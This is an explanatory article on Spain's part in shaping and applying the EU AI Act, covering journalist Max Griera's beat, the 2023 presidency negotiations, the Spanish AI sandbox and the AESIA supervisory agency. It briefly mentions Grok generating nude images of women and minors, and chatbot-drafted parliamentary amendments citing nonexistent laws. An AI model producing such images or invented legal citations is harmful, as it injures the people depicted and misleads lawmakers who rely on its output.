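# Max Griera, Spain's AI governance and the AESIA agency

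## Who is Max Griera, and what has Griera reported about Spain and AI?

Max Griera is a journalist who covers the European Parliament for POLITICO Europe, the Brussels-based sister of the American political news outlet. Griera joined in 2024 from Euractiv, another news site that specialises in EU affairs. In the same years, the EU negotiated, passed and began to apply its first general law on artificial intelligence. Spain played an unusually large part in this. Its government chaired the last months of the main negotiations, set up an early trial of the rules with companies and founded a national agency to enforce them.

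### The AI Act in outline

The law is Regulation 2024/1689, or the AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets duties accordingly. It imposes almost no duties on spam filters and many on programs that rank job applicants, and it bans a few uses of AI.

Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation, listed the illegal uses of AI when he presented the government's AI bill in May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Spain approves draft law adapting the EU AI Act into national legislation*, he named AI that sways people without their noticing or exploits their weaknesses, systems that sort people by their biometric data, social scoring, predictive surveillance, emotion recognition, the scraping of facial images and real-time identification of people. Social scoring means rating people on their conduct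 or character and then treating them worse for it in unrelated matters. Facial scraping means collecting face images in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database. Some of the bans are narrower than their names suggest. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, and police may still use real-time facial recognition in public for a few serious purposes, such as searching for an abducted person.

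High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict duties because people use them in fields such as hiring, credit, education and border control. The company that builds one has to assess its risks, check the data behind it, document how it works and design it so that a person can supervise and overrule it. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, delayed them so that technical standards could be ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. MEPs passed the AI part of the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parliament's earlier position, from March 2026, gave the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws, according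 to Hyperight's *EU’s “Digital Omnibus” Passes*.

Other duties concern transparency. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that falsely appears authentic) must disclose it. The makers of general-purpose models, the kind that power ChatGPT, have their own transparency and copyright obligations, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) credits Parliament with shaping those rules, and also with individuals' rights to complain about an AI system and to get an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that affects their rights.

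The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and member states enforce almost everything else. Each state must name market surveillance authorities, which inspect AI systems and can punish breaches, and notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that certify high-risk products. A product that already has a regulator generally stays with that regulator, as DLA Piper's *Spain government approves the draft organic law on the proper use* (2026) explains for Spain. The same European rule may therefore be enforced more strictly in one country than in another, depending on whom the government appoints and what powers it gives them.

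### Why Spain matters

In July 2023, Spain took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. *Spanish EU Presidency and the AI Act*, a briefing from that period by the law firm Linklaters, lists the AI Act among the government's main goals for its six months. It also mentions the plan for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems against the legal requirements with the authorities' help, and describes AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, as the first authority of its kind in the EU.

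Spain's interest continued after its presidency. In January 2026, after Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, produced nude images of women and minors, the government proposed an EU-wide ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. Negotiators agreed to it on 7 May. The prime minister's office credits Spain in *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the same amendments, quotes a negotiator who was proud that "this Parliament fought for the ban". Both accounts can be true, since such an amendment needs the agreement of governments and MEPs, but official claims of credit for EU decisions call for some caution.

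In September 2026, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez argued that those who control AI cannot be the ones to regulate it, according to Reuters' *Spanish PM Sanchez says AI industry cannot be self-regulated* (2026).

### Griera's career, set against the Spanish dates

Griera studied EU law and sociology at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. When POLITICO Europe hired Griera to cover the European Parliament, Talking Biz News reported that Griera had covered EU politics and institutions at Euractiv. That job included writing stories and coordinating correspondents for The Capitals, a daily morning newsletter.

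Griera has written about the European Parliament as an institution for both Euractiv and POLITICO. *EU Parliament continues sidelining Irish Gaelic and Maltese languages*, published by Euractiv, covers how the Parliament treats two of its official languages. *EU Parliament chief seeks probe into Russia-friendly lawmaker* (Griera, 2026), published by POLITICO, is about the Luxembourg MEP Fernand Kartheiser.

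The Spanish events divide between the two jobs as follows.

| Date | Spain and AI | Griera's employer |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | Spain holds the Council presidency | Euractiv |
| August 2023 | The government approves AESIA's statute | Euractiv |
| November 2023 | A royal decree sets the rules of the sandbox | Euractiv |
| March 2025 | The government approves the first version of its draft AI law | POLITICO Europe |
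| May 2026 | The government approves a second version and sends it to parliament | POLITICO Europe |

No article signed by Griera on the presidency's AI negotiations, the sandbox, AESIA or the draft AI law has turned up at either outlet or in their newsletters. "Chaining the chatbots: Spain closes in on AI Act", a POLITICO article that could be mistaken for Griera's, is by other writers and appeared in June 2023, about a year before Griera joined.

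Griera's assignment may partly explain the lack of bylined stories about Spanish AI. AESIA, the sandbox and the draft law are products of the Spanish government, and a reporter covering the European Parliament would have no particular reason to follow them. That doesn't explain the lack of stories about Spain's EU presidency, which was part of EU politics. Griera may have handled a Spanish AI story without a byline, since a newsletter coordinator also commissions and edits stories that appear under other names or none, but no such story can be credited to Griera.

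### The nearest work: labels on political advertising

Griera's reporting in those years relates loosely to AI policy, and twice it involves Spain. The closest match is the EU's law on political advertising, which was part of Griera's beat at Euractiv in November 2023. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the law on the evening of 6 November, with Spain's presidency representing the governments. The European Parliament's *Political advertising* gives the official account. The law bans non-EU entities from financing political advertisements in the EU and creates a public database of the advertisements. Sandro Gozi, the lead MEP, said that citizens would easily spot a political advertisement and see who was behind it.

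The main requirement is a label showing people that they are looking at a political advertisement, who is behind it, and whether it was targeted at them. Brussels Signal's *All political advertising to be labelled under tough new EU rules* (2023) reports that online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if the person supplied the data and separately agreed to that use, and that they may never profile people by political belief or ethnic origin. Sponsors from outside the EU may not fund political advertisements in the three months before a vote.

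This resembles the AI Act's transparency duty, but the advertising label discloses who paid, while the AI label discloses how the content was made. A genuine photograph in a paid campaign needs only the advertising label. A deepfake that a private user posts for free may need only the AI label, and a paid campaign video with a faked speech by an opponent would need both. The advertising rules came too late for the European election of June 2024, as EUobserver's *EU tightens rules on political advertising* reported that they would start in 2025.

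### Spyware, and a second Spanish connection

A month earlier, Griera reported on spyware. The Parliament had spent more than a year investigating European governments' use of Pegasus and similar tools. Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group, takes over a target's phone. The countries examined included Spain, Greece, Poland, Hungary and Cyprus. The inquiry ended in the spring of 2023 with a call for much tighter rules, and the Commission replied that autumn.

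Euractiv's October 2023 report drew on a copy of that reply and interviews with MEPs from several parties. The European Conservative's *EU Parliament Wants Further Spyware Investigation* retells it at length and credits Euractiv but no individual reporter. Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch liberal who had drafted the inquiry's findings, told Euractiv that the 15-page letter "does not qualify as a response" and wanted a second committee of inquiry. Saskia Bricmont, a Green, thought the Commission had the power to propose a law but lacked the will. Jeroen Lenaers, the conservative who had chaired the inquiry, was just as unhappy with the letter but preferred to keep pressing for the existing recommendations.

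The split did not strictly follow party lines. Citing the same Euractiv report, Pitz writes in *EU-Abgeordnete erwägen zweiten Staatstrojaner-Ausschuss*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, that the German Social Democrat Katarina Barley backed a second inquiry, while Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Socialist and chair of the civil liberties committee, opposed it.

Netzpolitik.org also published the Commission's letter, which shows that the MEPs had a point. The letter goes through the recommendations but mostly lists what the Commission is already doing. The Commission offers only to explore a "non-legislative initiative" on common standards for spyware, and it leaves investigations of abuse to national authorities and courts. The letter also repeats Parliament's fairly mild verdict on Spain, which was that the legal framework was broadly in line with the EU treaties but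 needed some reforms and proper application in practice. For Poland and Hungary, the verdict was "major contraventions". Parliament later adopted a resolution criticising the lack of follow-up by 425 votes to 108, according to the European Parliament's *Spyware*.

None of this is AI regulation, but it raises a problem that the AI Act shares. MEPs can write or demand rules for the whole EU, but much of their effect depends on whether national authorities will act against companies or their own governments.

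### At POLITICO: Musk, Huawei and the Parliament's own chatbots

On 10 January 2025 POLITICO published "Elon Musk's man in the European Parliament", about Fidias Panayiotou, a YouTube personality whom Cypriot voters had elected as an independent MEP the year before. Griera wrote it with Eliza Gkritsi, and an essay by Moreira (2025) for the Portuguese youth group EuroDefense-Jovem cites them both. Musk owns X and founded the company that built Grok, but the article's stated subject is a politician's link to a rich and powerful supporter, and its headline does not mention AI law.

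Cyprus Mail's *Fidias denies being Elon Musk's puppet* (2025) reported that Panayiotou disputed the description in a video on X less than two weeks later. Panayiotou preferred to be known as someone Musk likes, and said of the two of them that "we didn't chat in person or via text". Panayiotou did confirm that Musk had commented on and shared the MEP's posts about parliamentary work, and had suggested that Panayiotou should be president of Europe, which Panayiotou called funny. The significance of this online praise remains in dispute.

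In 2025, Griera also reported for POLITICO on the Belgian investigation into suspected bribery by lobbyists for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. This is another story about outside influence on MEPs. It involves a technology firm, but the suspicions concern money and favours, not AI systems.

AI has since become a more direct part of the Parliament beat. In 2026 POLITICO reported that the Parliament was building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, to stop MEPs and staff from pasting draft laws into public chatbots. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* summarizes the POLITICO story but does not name the reporter, so the story cannot be attributed to Griera. About 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, were using AI every day. Committee chairs had complained of a surge in amendments, some of which cited laws that do not exist. The new platform offers models from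 Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, and users choose among them based on the task's sensitivity.

Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, wanted MEPs to lead by example as the Act's transparency rules took effect. Parliament's own rules required staff to mark their work as "AI-assisted" if they had used an AI tool, as TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop* also reported, but MEPs did not have to disclose that a chatbot had written their amendments.

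## How did Spain help to shape and test the AI Act?

In the second half of 2023, Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, negotiated the AI Act in Brussels on behalf of the EU's governments while her department in Madrid was setting up the sandbox. In May, the Council of the EU's *Work programme of the incoming Presidency* (2023) had promised Spain's "best effort" in the negotiations and "the first preliminary results" from the sandbox. Artigas secured a deal three weeks before Spain's presidency ended, but the sandbox did not start work with companies until 2025.

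### What a Council presidency can do

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. EU governments agreed on their version in December 2022, and MEPs agreed on theirs in June 2023. Negotiators for both sides then met with the Commission, in talks called trilogues, to agree on a single text.

The presidency speaks for the governments in trilogues. It also chairs the meetings where national officials prepare for them, so it decides which disputes come up first and which compromises the other governments consider. But to accept something Parliament wants, it has to ask the member states' ambassadors for what EU officials call flexibility, or for a new mandate.

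The negotiations can get very detailed. In April 2026, Cyprus held the presidency and was negotiating the amendments that include the ban on sexual deepfakes. According to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), the ambassadors had already given Cyprus flexibility on five topics, and it asked for more on two of them. One open question was how to define intimate parts.

Governments normally decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Any four states can block a law if they have more than 35% of the population between them. The opposition of France, Germany and Italy in November 2023 threatened the AI Act because they have nearly half the population and needed only one ally to block it.

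### From July to December 2023

Spain began by asking governments how far they would shift their positions on four issues. Three were on the agenda for a meeting of national officials on 5 July, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*.

One issue was the definition of AI. Parliament had adopted the wording of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while the Council had kept only parts of it. Spain could move towards Parliament's position, keep the Council's wording or wait for further guidance from the OECD.

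Another disputed question was whether anyone should have to study a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before it came into use. MEPs wanted to require this, but the governments thought the existing checks under data protection law were enough. Spain suggested accepting the study but dropping the six-week consultation that MEPs wanted beforehand.

Officials also had to discuss which systems count as high-risk. The Council's test was how much a system's output influences a decision. Parliament wanted providers to assess the risk themselves and an authority to rule on claims of exemption. A possible compromise was binding rules with clear criteria for companies to apply.

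The fourth issue, measures to support innovation, is the part of the law that deals with sandboxes. Spain raised it in a paper of 10 July, eight days before the next trilogue, as reported in Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*.

The hardest dispute came in the autumn, over foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products. Spain proposed a tiered system with stricter rules for the more powerful models. The proposal made some early progress, but then France, Germany and Italy opposed it. They wanted codes of conduct, initially without sanctions, according to an informal paper obtained by Euractiv, where Griera then worked, and summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three countries' change of position to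 pressure from their own AI companies and thought the change could endanger the whole Act. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

On 1 December the member states approved a revised mandate for Spain, though some still doubted that the next trilogue would be the last, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement*. Artigas told ministers on 5 December that "we have enough flexibility to discuss with Parliament". The high-risk rules, police use of AI and generative models were still open. Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023) called generative models the real hurdle. The trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December and ended late on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks by Agence Europe's count. The two sides announced the deal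 on 9 December.

### How much of the deal was Spain's?

Spain's influence is clearest in the rules on foundation models. The final Act divides these models into tiers, as Spain proposed, and its rules for them are binding, which the three largest member states had resisted. Even here, Spain shares the credit with the Commission, which wrote the compromise, and with Parliament, which had pushed for rules on such models.

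The test for high-risk systems also resembles the middle way from July. Under Article 6 of the final Act, a provider in a listed field such as hiring can avoid the high-risk duties if its system meets one of several conditions, for example that it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider assesses this itself and must document its assessment. This doesn't prove that Spain wrote the rule, since Parliament had also wanted providers to assess themselves.

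Other outcomes came mainly from outside Spain's presidency. The definition of AI follows the OECD's approach, as eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* notes, and Parliament had backed that approach before Spain took over the Council presidency. Parliament also proposed the fundamental rights assessment. The final version is narrower, covering public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score borrowers, and it omits the six-week consultation, as Spain had suggested.

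Spain can fairly claim credit for the timing, though the European election due in June 2024 also helped. Both sides knew that lawyers and translators would need the spring to finish the text. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, thanked "the resilience of the European Parliament" for the result.

The Spanish government has sometimes overstated what its presidency achieved. In April 2025 it listed the Act's approval during its presidency among Spain's firsts. But the December 2023 deal was provisional, and the Parliament and the Council still had to adopt it formally, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explained. The governments' ambassadors endorsed the final text unanimously in February 2024, when Belgium held the presidency. CISAC, the international federation of authors' societies, welcomes that vote on its page *Artificial intelligence act*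 (2023).

### The rules of the sandbox

Spain and the Commission presented the sandbox in Brussels in June 2022. The trade site ESMARTCITY (2023) reported that pre-registration opened in October 2023, and the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023) provided the legal basis in November. The AI Act had not yet been adopted, so the decree took its requirements from the EU governments' 2022 negotiating position. The decree was to last at most three years.

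Companies and public bodies could apply if they were resident in Spain, had a permanent establishment there, or joined a group led by a Spanish member. They needed a high-risk system, a general-purpose system or a foundation model that was ready for the market or close to it. Each provider could enter only one system. An organisation that used a system could take part alongside its provider. The decree excluded military systems and four of the uses that the Act would later ban: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring and, with some exceptions, real-time biometric identification by police in public places.

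Participants first agreed on a plan with the ministry. They then had to make their system meet the requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. After that they assessed their own compliance, handed in the documents and defended the result in front of officials. A participant whose documents fell short had three months to fix them or leave. Those who passed still had to set up a system for monitoring their product in use and write a report on how the changes had affected the gender gap.

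In return they got technical guides, training, personal advice and access to a panel of unpaid independent experts. The state promised to keep their business secrets confidential, and at the end it would give them a certificate and an evaluation of their results.

The decree gave participants no immunity. They had to follow data protection law throughout, and they were liable for harm their system caused if they had broken the rules or been careless. A company couldn't use its self-assessment as proof of compliance outside the sandbox, and a new medical device still needed its ordinary certification before going on sale. The final AI Act gives more protection to companies in the sandboxes that it requires member states to set up. Authorities cannot fine them under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the official guidance in good faith. The lack of this protection made little difference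 to the Spanish participants, because the high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply when the trial ended.

### Who wanted to take part, and who got in?

Artigas told the startup news site Sifted that 52 organisations had expressed interest and 137 experts had volunteered by late October 2023 (*Spain fires the starting gun for its AI sandbox*, 2023). She expected the first round to last six months. She also said participants would receive no public money, which the decree confirmed a few days later.

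The startups that spoke to Sifted were worried about the workload. Nico de Luis, chief executive of the recruitment company Shakers, said financial support would let it hire one more person to handle the paperwork and deal with government. Santi Molins of TalentFY, which scores job candidates, said his company had eight people and no lawyers. Justo Hidalgo of the industry group Adigital wanted a subsidy and something like a quality badge for companies that complied.

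Artigas replied that subsidies would be "discriminatory" and that taking part would already give companies "a competitive advantage". She said companies that couldn't spare the staff shouldn't join. Her claim of a competitive advantage conflicts with the decree's preamble, which says the sandbox creates none because everyone would get to read the resulting guides. If the guides did spread the benefit to everyone, the participants were contributing their own staff time to a public good.

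The new digital ministry opened the formal call for applications more than a year later, on 23 December 2024 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024). The call closed on 30 January 2025, after a one-week extension, and drew 44 applications. The ministry scored them and published its provisional choice of 12 in April, in its *Propuesta de resolución de la convocatoria para el acceso al entorno controlado* (2025). The descriptions below come from the ministry's accompanying announcement, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

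| Field | Organisation | What the system does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Rates people's credit risk from their bank transactions | 77.00 |
| Essential services | A Galician research centre (FCITICG) | Processes transcripts of emergency calls | 65.45 |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines | 78.85 |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds on surveillance video | 72.13 |
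| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs | 77.08 |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with projects | 53.98 |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Spots incidents in transport networks | 81.50 |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data flows in electricity distribution | 71.08 |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about work instructions | 63.33 |
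| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated phone calls | 69.60 |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps to treat and prevent sleep problems | 68.20 |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Assesses the risk of diabetes and similar diseases | 60.45 |

The ministry took the two best eligible systems in each field and added Made of Genes for variety. Shakers therefore got in with the lowest score on the list, while the Galician health service's tool for searching medical records scored 67.5 and missed out because it had many competitors in medical devices. No applicants from education, migration or justice were selected, so the trial produced no experience in those fields, where mistakes can seriously harm the people concerned.

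Nine applicants, including the online exam supervision company SMOWL, failed because their applications did not show that their system was high-risk under the decree. The final AI Act lists the monitoring of students during tests as high-risk, but the decree's list, copied from the 2022 draft, does not. That may be why the ministry turned SMOWL down. If so, the ministry used an outdated definition to exclude a company that would need the sandbox's help.

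Deale, a 30-person financial technology company, told Sifted it had applied in 2023. Neither Deale nor TalentFY appears among the accepted or rejected applicants of 2025. Their absence is consistent with the complaint about workload, but a wait of more than a year could also have discouraged them.

### The 16 guides

The sandbox's main product is a set of guides to the high-risk rules. Under the decree, the ministry would give participants preliminary versions, participants would report what was unclear or unworkable, and officials and experts would revise the text before publishing it. Lidia Vidal, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Spain legislates for first EU AI Act regulatory sandbox*, expected that the Commission could then use the results for EU-wide guidelines.

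Óscar López, the digital minister, announced the guides on 11 December 2025, and AESIA put them on its website. Guides 1 and 2 introduce the Act with worked examples, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Guides 3 to 15 each cover a subject such as data governance, human oversight or incident reporting, and guide 16 explains checklists that a company can use to find its gaps and plan how to close them.

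The guides are not binding. In its introductory guide, AESIA (2025) presents the advice as a stopgap until the EU's harmonised technical standards are ready, and promises an update once the Digital Omnibus passes. At first the guides were available only in Spanish, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted, which made them less useful to regulators and companies elsewhere.

AESIA (2025) describes the guides as the result of the sandbox's "work, learning and experience". That is plausible but hard to check. The ministry had drafts before the first company joined, and the guides came out eight months into the trial, with six months left. Without access to the drafts, outsiders cannot tell how much the companies changed the guides.

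### Was it a success?

The sandbox ran far behind the timetable promised in May 2023. When Spain's presidency ended, the sandbox had a decree and a list of interested organisations but no participants, and so no results. The guides arrived two years after the presidency, and the trial took about 14 months instead of six. One advantage of the delay was that the companies could prepare for the law as adopted rather than for a draft that was still changing. The guides also appeared before the high-risk duties took effect, in time to be useful.

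The government celebrated the end of the trial on 12 June 2026. Eleven of the 12 systems had finished, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which does not name the twelfth or explain what happened to it. María González Veracruz, who now holds Artigas's old post, said the project had shown that "it is possible to innovate while we regulate", in the English version, Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026).

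An 11 out of 12 completion rate is decent evidence that companies can work through the requirements with a lot of free expert help. It's weaker evidence about other companies, because the participants were volunteers whom the ministry had picked partly for the maturity of their systems, and they included Airbus and the owner of a large job site. The startups' objection in 2023 was about cost, and the closing announcement gives no figures for the hours or money participants spent. The decree requires the ministry to publish a report with its conclusions and recommendations, which would be the natural place for such figures, but the announcement mentions only the guides.

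Outside praise has also focused on the guides. A commentary published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes them as among the first structured interpretations of the Act from any public authority in Europe and predicts that they will influence other regulators. Judging the trial itself would require evidence from the participants, but under the decree's confidentiality rules much of that evidence stays with the ministry and the companies. At the closing event, AESIA announced further sandboxes, which it plans to open under the government's AI bill.

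## What is AESIA, and what has it done?

AESIA's job is to supervise AI in Spain and to advise and train the people who build and use it. By December 2024, when the digital ministry invited companies to apply for the sandbox, the government had been planning the agency for at least three years. It had existed in law for 15 months, but its first employees were still working from home. The public record to late 2026 contains much more advice than enforcement.

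### From the 2022 budget to the statute

The plan entered law through the 2022 state budget, which parliament passed in December 2021. The budget law's 130th additional provision authorised the government to promote a law creating an AI supervisory agency. The agency was also part of Spain's recovery plan, the reforms and investments that the country promised in return for EU pandemic funds.

An act of parliament must authorise a Spanish state agency. AESIA's authorisation came a year later, in a law of 21 December 2022 that deals mainly with start-ups. The government approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023 in *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), which appears in the official gazette, the BOE.

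The EU was still negotiating the AI Act at the time. According to DataGuidance, the draft required each member state to have a "national supervisory authority" to apply the regulation, coordinate the country's work on it, act as the Commission's contact and sit on a European AI board. Spain designed AESIA for that role.

### The contest for the seat

The government chose where AESIA would be based before parliament had authorised the agency. Under a decree of March 2022, towns and regions compete to host new state bodies. An advisory commission attached to the Ministry of Territorial Policy checks the bids and assists the Council of Ministers, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial (2022). Ministers ordered an urgent procedure for AESIA, partly because the budget law called for the agency to be created within the year.

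Bidders had one month from 6 October 2022. Fourteen bids arrived on time, from big cities such as Barcelona and Zaragoza and smaller ones such as Segovia and Ourense. Onda and Sant Cugat del Vallès bid late, citing a technical fault on the government's website. The commission admitted their bids because nobody could rule out such a fault, according to BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022). The economy and digital ministry then rated three of the 16 bids excellent: those from A Coruña, Alicante and Granada. On 5 December the commission recommended A Coruña, and the Council of Ministers chose it the same day.

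The commission liked A Coruña's universities, AI companies, air and rail links, and help for families who moved there, as well as the building, La Terraza, which had five times the required space. ESMARTCITY (2022) reported that the decision was unanimous and that the government's stated aims were to decentralise the public sector and fight depopulation. Decentralisation is a good reason not to choose Madrid, but Alicante and Granada would have served it just as well. A Coruña is an odd place to fight depopulation because it is one of Galicia's two largest cities, though the government hoped that skilled jobs would keep people in the region.

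Granada's mayor, Francisco Cuenca, had said that the unity of the city's institutions gave it an unbeatable strength, according to Ayuntamiento de Granada. The city council challenged the choice of A Coruña in the Supreme Court, in one of the two cases in BOE's *Resolución de 16 de marzo de 2023* (2023), and lost. Cuenca's successor called the ruling "unfair", and the provincial and Andalusian governments called the choice "partisan", according to Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*. Party loyalty alone can't explain the choice, since both cities had mayors from the prime minister's Socialist party in 2022.

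### A late start

After the government approved AESIA's statute, Inside Privacy reported that the agency was supposed to start work in December 2023. In line with that date, the statute required the governing council to hold its first meeting within three months and appoint a director there. The ministry announced the council's members in mid-December, with Carme Artigas as chair, according to ESMARTCITY (2023). But the council did not appoint a director, Ignasi Belda, until June 2024. María Teresa Ledo, who had replaced Artigas as secretary of state, signed the notice in BOE (2024).

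José Luis Escrivá, then the digital minister, presented the agency and its new logo on 19 June 2024. Recruitment had not yet begun. The government expected to finish fitting out La Terraza that summer, according to La Moncloa's *Escrivá* (2024).

In February 2025, AESIA's staff moved into a temporary office on the first floor of the Casa de Veeduría in A Coruña while builders completely renovated La Terraza, its planned headquarters. The agency's website opened at about the same time, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña* (2025). The agency seems to have moved to La Terraza since then, because Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) gives that building as its seat.

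AESIA had about 30 staff in August 2025, according to AESIA (2025). In December 2025 the ministry expected the number to reach 55 in the following quarter. That forecast is the latest published figure, and it exceeds the government's autumn 2022 plan for 40 people, reported in *What to expect from Europe’s first AI oversight agency* (2023), an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making.

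AlgorithmWatch reported that AESIA's initial budget was €5 million and that Artigas's department was arguing with other ministries for more. Under the statute, the digital ministry pays AESIA's expenses until a law gives the agency its own budget. No later total has turned up, so it is unclear whether the budget has grown with the staff.

The staff forecast came with the news that Alberto Gago would replace Belda, who had led the agency for 18 months. The ministry's only stated reason was that it wanted "a new stage". Gago had spent eight years at the European Commission, working on health policy and data laws, and then four as an adviser to Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation. He had helped to design the sandbox, set up AESIA and negotiate the AI Act during Spain's presidency, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish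 Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025).

### Who controls the agency?

Gago's last job was in the ministry that controls AESIA. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, currently María González Veracruz, is automatically the agency's president. The president chairs the governing council, breaks tied votes and proposes candidates for director.

The council has nine members: the president, the director, four officials from the digital ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert in AI. The president, the director and the digital ministry's officials together hold two-thirds of the seats. The council must meet at least every six months. It supervises the agency's work, approves its accounts and draft budget, and appoints or dismisses the director. Three of its members form a control commission, which checks the agency's finances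 and its progress towards its targets.

The director runs the agency day to day, under ministry guidelines and a four-year contract that sets its goals. The director oversees two main departments, one for test environments and public-sector AI and the other for certification, supervision and training. A general secretariat looks after staff, money and legal affairs.

Under its statute, AESIA has "full autonomy" in its work, and the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias. An agency inside a ministry can meet that standard if the ministry does not interfere in individual cases. But the statute gives the director no fixed term, and the president can propose dismissing the director to a council in which the ministry has most of the votes. This matters most when AESIA has to judge AI that the government uses or promotes.

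### What the agency is for

AESIA's statutory tasks include inspecting AI systems and checking that they comply with Spanish and European law. It must not take over the work of existing regulators in fields such as medicines and employment. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) says AESIA has had full power to impose fines since August 2025, but whether this is correct depends on the state of Spanish law.

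Under its statute, AESIA can examine a public body's AI system on its own initiative and issue a binding report on whether the body may launch it or keep using it. For private companies, the statute allowed only non-binding opinions until the new AI rules took effect. Spanish authorities had already used several algorithms for years, according to AlgorithmWatch, including VioGén, which police use to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence. No binding report on any such system has come to light.

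Much of the rest of AESIA's job is advice and promotion. It is supposed to encourage sandboxes, run a voluntary certification scheme, write practical guides, organise training and give judges technical help on request. It must also support energy-efficient AI, look for bias against women and ethnic minorities, and stimulate the market for innovative AI. The same agency thus helps companies succeed and decides whether they have broken the rules. That can work, since a company may find it easier to ask for advice early than to fix a finished product, but the agency must be willing to enforce the rules against firms it has helped.

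At the launch in 2024, the government also gave AESIA the role of a "think & do tank" that would follow trends and encourage public debate. It wanted the agency to work with other EU supervisors and take part in global talks on AI. By August 2025, AESIA had helped Spain reach the maximum permitted number of participants in about 20 EU working groups.

### Was AESIA the EU's first AI supervisor?

When the contest to host AESIA began in 2022, before the agency existed, Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy announced that Spain would be the first EU country with a state agency for supervising AI. Inside Privacy went further and called AESIA "the first AI regulatory body in the EU".

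The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* gives the most accurate version, describing Spain as the first member state to set up a *dedicated* AI supervision agency. "Dedicated" matters because other regulators were already supervising AI. Inside Privacy points out that the AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, would go on regulating AI applications that process personal data. AESIA was also first only in having a statute. In August 2023 it had no director, staff or office, and the law it was meant to enforce did not yet exist.

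A national government can set up an agency at any time and give it staff and tasks under national law. The member state must separately designate the authority that will use the AI Act's powers, and the deadline for this was 2 August 2025. On 1 August 2025, AESIA, the first dedicated AI agency in the EU, was still waiting for its formal role, writing that it "will be designated" as Spain's main market surveillance authority and single point of contact with the EU.

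Starting early also had a drawback. Spain had prepared for the single national supervisor proposed in the draft Act, but the final Act lets countries divide the work among several authorities. But the early start let AESIA hire people and join the EU working groups before most of the Act's duties applied.

### Did the plan leave out civil society?

In February 2023, half a year before the statute, AlgorithmWatch described the plan as "very industry-friendly" with "little space to civil society". In September 2022, more than 50 organisations had asked the government to let them help design the agency. Artigas met several of their representatives a few weeks later. Participants told AlgorithmWatch that she had rejected the idea, and four months after the meeting nobody from the government had contacted them again.

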